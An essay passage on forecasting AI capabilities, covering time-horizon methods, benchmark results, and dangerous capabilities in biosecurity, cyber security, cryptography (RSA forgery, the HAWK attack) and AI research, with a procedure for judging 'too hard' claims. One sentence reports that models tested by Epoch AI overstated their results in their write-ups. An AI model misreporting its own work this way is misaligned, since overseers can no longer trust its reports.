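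The method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the data determine the shape of the relationship. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch covers almost four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the average rate, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the period when AI crossed it could overestimate the speed of later progress. Their more flexible curves also predicted held-out results better.

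A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that an agent's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. Its title suggests a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. The success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the 50% horizon. Under this model, o3's 80% horizon would be 35 minutes and its 99% horizon would be under two minutes.

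The same article notes that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, which suits the way companies train these models. It also notes that some tasks people do quickly are hard for AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) raises another problem, that each new benchmark needs its own study of how long people take, and tries to estimate human times from the performance of AI models instead.

### Questions that take people a minute

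Human time is not a good measure of difficulty for every kind of task, because models with horizons of hours still fail at some tasks that take people a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people typically answered in about a minute each. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has only a handful of plausible answers, but several models got it wrong.

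The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2%. Both are much newer than o3, whose 110-minute horizon would imply 99.4% success on one-minute tasks if the failure rate were constant over time.

People and models also did badly on different kinds of questions. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest categories. Even within the final set, models did slightly better on questions that three of four people had solved (93%) than on those all four had solved (89%).

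Part of this result comes from how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and for the final set they also required that most people could answer them. Questions chosen this way can't show how human and AI difficulty are related across all tasks, but they do show that AI can be unreliable at tasks people find quick and easy. This matters to anyone who uses the time people take on a task to forecast AI performance on tasks involving vision.

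The exam also measured consistency by grouping the questions into sets of four close variants. To pass a set, a model had to answer each variant correctly on all four tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of the sets (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4% of them because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Calculations that compound a constant error rate over many steps can therefore be too pessimistic here, although they were too optimistic for Claude's Tower of Hanoi solutions.

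### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question on 18 scales instead of giving it a single difficulty number. The scales include logical reasoning, attention, spatial reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. According to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the scales, GPT-4o scores each question from 0 to 5 on every scale by following a written description of the levels.

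A question about an obscure chemical reaction might score high on scientific knowledge and low on spatial reasoning, while a water jug puzzle would score low on scientific knowledge and high on logic. Comparing these scores with a model's past results gives a profile of its abilities. Zhou and colleagues then train a second program to predict from a new question's scores whether the model will answer it correctly. They report high predictive power even for types of task and benchmarks that the program was not trained on.

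Unlike the time humans take or the number of states, this approach can explain why GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro fail different puzzles. It also works before any model has tried the new task. But the scores depend on the judgement of the model that assigns them, and they only predict whether an existing model will succeed. To predict when a future model will succeed, a forecaster would have to extrapolate how quickly each ability is improving.

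### Mathematics, where the search has no fixed size

Size measures can't be applied to most open problems in mathematics, because nobody knows how long a proof will be. No program can calculate, for every statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, another program could try every proof up to that length and settle whether the statement is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle this for every statement.

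The length of a known proof isn't a reliable measure of difficulty either. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude in November 2026, ran to 17 million lines of computer-checked code, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a version posted five days later that needed only 76,000 lines.

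Forecasters of AI mathematics have therefore relied on judgement and past performance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, after looking at past questions and medal cutoffs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, gave at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. This result favours Yudkowsky's estimate by about two to one, but a single event is weak evidence, and both researchers had thought a gold unlikely.

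FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, sorts problems into tiers by how hard they are for human mathematicians. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem left that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

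Human difficulty did predict the order here, since AI reached gold at a contest for school students before it mastered research-level problems. It didn't predict that the second would follow only fourteen months after the first. Extrapolating from trends couldn't have predicted that in July 2025 either, because Tier 4 was new and had no past scores.

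## What the record implies for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Some forecasts concern tasks that people hope AI will not master soon, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or doing AI research with little human oversight. No computer could try every possible protein, program input, encryption key or training method, but whether that is reassuring depends on how many of them would work.

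### When one good answer is enough

If K of N possibilities would work, a random search needs about N/K attempts, so a huge N is no obstacle if K is huge too. For example, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible proteins with 80 amino acids, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak reported making trillions of these proteins at random and looking for any that would bind ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They estimated that about one in 10¹¹ could. By that estimate, a random search takes about 10¹¹ attempts, which a laboratory can manage.

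Recognizing promising candidates reduces the number of attempts needed, as it did when AlphaGo chose Go moves. The total time also depends on how long each candidate takes to test. A chess program scores a position in a fraction of a second, but a biologist may need weeks to test a protein.

| Task | Possibilities | What success takes |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein of 80 amino acids | 10¹⁰⁴ | Any protein that does the job |
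| Attack a program that reads 100 bytes | 10²⁴¹ inputs | One input that triggers a flaw |
| Defend the same program by testing it | 10²⁴¹ inputs | A check of every input |
| Guess a 128-bit key | 3 × 10³⁸ | The one right key, with no hints from wrong guesses |
| Improve how AI models learn | No fixed number | Any method better than the current best |

Only guessing a key and defending a program by testing come close to needing an exhaustive search. In the second case, more possibilities make the program harder to defend, because the defender has to check them all while the attacker needs only one flaw. This is like the difference between solving a game and beating a champion at it. Defenders can sometimes avoid the search by proving mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. For protein design and AI research, the number of possibilities is almost useless for forecasting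 when AI will succeed.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The experts gave dated forecasts, and 59% of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

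The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change in thirteen scenarios where language models gained a new ability. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures.

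The median expert expected AI to match the team in 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, matched it when researchers gave it the test. The forecast was therefore late by about five years or more. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that AI systems outperform 94% of expert virologists on questions from the experts' own sub-areas.

The forecasters could have avoided this mistake without a theory of difficulty. They were trying to estimate the date of something that was about to happen or already had, so they would have learned more from running the test on the newest model than from any argument about how hard virology is.

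Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which novices attempted molecular biology tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The models were less useful than most of them expected. The forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without the models. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group would succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did.

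AI therefore beat forecasts on a written test but fell short of them in the laboratory. The experts who raised their risk estimate to 1.5% took a high test score as a sign that models would help people do dangerous work. The trial suggests that the link between test scores and such help is weaker than it looks, at least for novices and the models in the trial.

### How fast cyber abilities are growing

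The UK government's AI Security Institute has repeatedly measured AI's cyber abilities, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

The UK AI Security Institute also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on an 80% success rate and on progress since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did significantly better than the faster trend implied.

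The revision changes forecast dates substantially. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes 5.3 doublings, or about 43 months at the first rate and 25 at the second. A forecaster who updated in February would have moved the date a year and a half earlier after only three months of new evidence.

The institute warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. The estimates apply only to tasks like those in its narrow set, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Real attacks may involve active defenders and systems the attacker has never seen, so a model's time horizon on these tasks could overstate what it can do in practice. The token limit could also lead the estimates to understate what a model can do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

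### Cryptography, where hardness is the safeguard

Cryptography depends on certain tasks staying too hard for anyone, including AI. Part of the protection comes simply from the number of possible keys. A million machines each trying a trillion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key by guessing, however capable the AI running them.

The other part is the belief that nobody can do much better than guessing or using the best known method. For systems in everyday use, this belief rests mainly on years of failed attempts to break them. Belief in the Exponential Time Hypothesis rested mainly on similar failures until October 2026.

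RSA, a widely used system, shows how different the two parts can be. Its security depends on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. For a 1,024-bit product, there are about 10¹⁵¹ primes of the right length to try, but the best known factoring methods don't try them one by one. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Four Billion Queries for One Forgery: AI Tests the Limits of RSA), reports an estimate of 500,000 to a million core-years for factoring such a number. At three billion steps a second, a million core-years is about 10²³ steps, so the number of primes overstates the difficulty by 128 orders of magnitude.

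In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains which figures DeepMind measured and which it only calculated.

The first finding concerns forging digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or software update is genuine. In some settings an attacker can forge a signature without recovering the secret key. The agents did this for a test key in a simulation, using 391 core-years of computing in less than four days. An earlier experiment by another group used 1,380 core-years over five months. Antipov attributes the reduction mainly to better code and organization rather than a new method of attack. Forging a signature this way takes less than a thousandth of the computing needed to factor the key, so anyone who judged the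 risk by the difficulty of factoring would have greatly underestimated it.

The second finding is a way to share work when attacking many keys of the same length. DeepMind calculates that factoring each additional key takes about one-thirtieth as much work as with earlier methods for large batches, but nobody has tried it on real keys.

DeepMind says keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. By the usual formula, going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work of factoring by about a billion, far more than savings of 3.5 or 30 times would offset. That margin would not protect the keys against a fundamentally faster method. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the original forgery technique, from September, also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

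A shortcut can also undo a system that has no record of gradual weakening. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model, working largely on its own, found the weakness in about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, with no change in key length. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency.

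HAWK was still only a candidate, but the next discoveries affected cryptography already in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had independently found weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name any algorithms and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

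US agencies had already issued a warning on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that two notices from that day differ in tone. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the main danger is to information that must stay secret for years, since an adversary can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

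The assurances that people give about cryptography have different foundations:

| Assurance | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Nobody can find a 128-bit key by guessing | Key length alone |
| Nobody can factor a 2,048-bit RSA key on ordinary computers | Key length, as long as nobody has a much faster factoring method |
| Post-quantum standards are unaffected by the new weaknesses | Different mathematics, in which nobody has found a practical shortcut |
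| The new weaknesses are no immediate threat | The judgement of companies and officials who have seen them |

Only the first would hold no matter what was discovered. The second is harder for outsiders to assess than it was in November, because the joint statement does not specify which systems the weaknesses affect. Researchers are already testing the third. In November, Anthropic released four papers on the type of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack them, though the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of such systems.

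### Uneven progress in AI research

AI research resembles protein design in that one good idea is enough, but testing an idea can mean paying for a training run. AI agents' progress on research tasks has been uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

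These figures can give quite different forecasts depending on how the trend is extended. If the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks keeps doubling every seven months, it reaches 90% in May 2027. If it keeps rising by 23 percentage points every seven months, it reaches 90% in November 2027. If the odds of success keep growing by the same factor, which gives an S-shaped curve, the date is around February 2028. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

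None of these dates is for automated AI research. In an earlier post from September, OpenAI defined an automated "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and said it had reached that goal. People still chose the research priorities and which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

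*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, which is closer to the ability that worries people. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of inventiveness.

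The monitoring of training runs, taken alone, would lead a forecaster to expect automated research soon. Epoch's test alone would suggest a longer wait, and it is the better guide to whether AI can make discoveries by itself. But the test covers a single problem, and AI has made major discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof much more easily than a laboratory can test a training method.

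### How to judge a claim that something is too hard for now

The forecasting record suggests a procedure for judging such claims. Factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key is a good example because the task is well defined, the keys are obsolete and the public records go back decades.

1. **Name the method that the claim rules out.** The 10¹⁵¹ possible primes rule out trying them one at a time. They don't rule out other ways of factoring, just as the size of Go's game tree ruled out brute force but not AlphaGo.
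2. **Look for shortcuts.** These include better algorithms, other routes to the same goal, approximate answers, and cheaper hardware or labour. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, this was enough to factor the 896-bit challenge number RSA-896 in ten days, with about 30 years of processor time. Forging signatures without the key is another route, for an attacker who doesn't need the key itself.
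3. **Compare the claim with the trend.** The largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored was 768 bits long in 2009, 829 in 2020 and 896 in September 2026. At the recent pace of about 10 bits a year, 1,024 bits would follow in about 2039.
4. **Widen the range.** Fourteen of the forecasts of when a program would beat the champion at chess, shogi or Go allow a comparison of the predicted wait with the actual one. Seven were right to within a factor of two and twelve to within a factor of five. Applied to the 12 or 13 years until 2039, a factor of five gives a range from 2029 to the late 2080s.
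5. **Set an early-warning test.** Choose an easier version of the task, and decide in advance what to do when AI passes it. For RSA this could be a 950-bit number.

The early end of that range is more plausible than it may look. DeepMind's forgery experiment used up to 300,000 processor cores. If factoring could use that many efficiently, a million core-years would take a little over three years, so a rich organization might factor a 1,024-bit key well before the trend reaches that size. Rather than wait for that to happen, NIST has long ruled out creating new signatures with 1,024-bit keys in its guidance.

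The fourteen forecasts are a rough basis for a rule. They concern three board games, and some came from the same poll. The count leaves out deadlines that programs met, because those don't give an exact predicted wait. The errors went in both directions, so the rule widens the range but gives no reason to move the central date earlier or later.

Smaller versions of a task make good warnings because size predicts difficulty well when the rules stay the same. Programs beat top professionals on the 9 × 9 Go board about seven years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol on the full one. In cyber security, success on apprentice-level tasks can give warning before models manage expert ones. In biology, a written test can prompt a controlled laboratory trial, which gives better evidence of how much a model helps in practice. The tests have to cover each major new model, or the result may come too late, as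 it did with o3 and the virology test.

### Failed trends and false alarms

One objection is that the procedure still relies on trends, which also fail. A forecaster in 2020 who extended the RSA records from 2009 would have expected someone to factor an 896-bit number in 2031, almost five years after it happened. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes two new records in just over two weeks, after six years without one. A trend would have been misleading for HAWK, because two years without a successful attack looked like evidence of safety.

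Widening the range covers the RSA-896 date but would have missed the virology result. If the median expert expected to wait about five years, dividing by five still leaves a year, and o3 matched the team sooner than that. Testing is the only reliable way to check for a capability that may already exist.

Warnings can also be wrong, and acting on them uses money and attention and displaces useful research. For two weeks in November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's cybersecurity agency had its experts review the claim for 2,048-bit keys. On 1 December Martin said the claims that RSA was broken were false, but the US government issued its warning the next day. Since nobody has named the affected systems, the public still can't tell how wrong the rumours were.

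How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much a response costs. If a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%, even if most such alarms are false. The increase in the biosecurity survey, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year in the chance of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people, means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. This could justify expensive safeguards if the estimate is right, but the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that a test score alone should trigger them.

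Some responses are worthwhile even if the alarm is false. Organizations already need post-quantum cryptography to protect against future quantum computers, so moving early mostly means doing the same work sooner. A ban on a line of research is harder to justify this way. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

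Secrecy also makes early warning harder. The two companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. That may be the right choice for security, but it prevents outside forecasters from adding the findings to a trend. Tests on public models will also give late warnings whenever a company has a stronger unreleased model.
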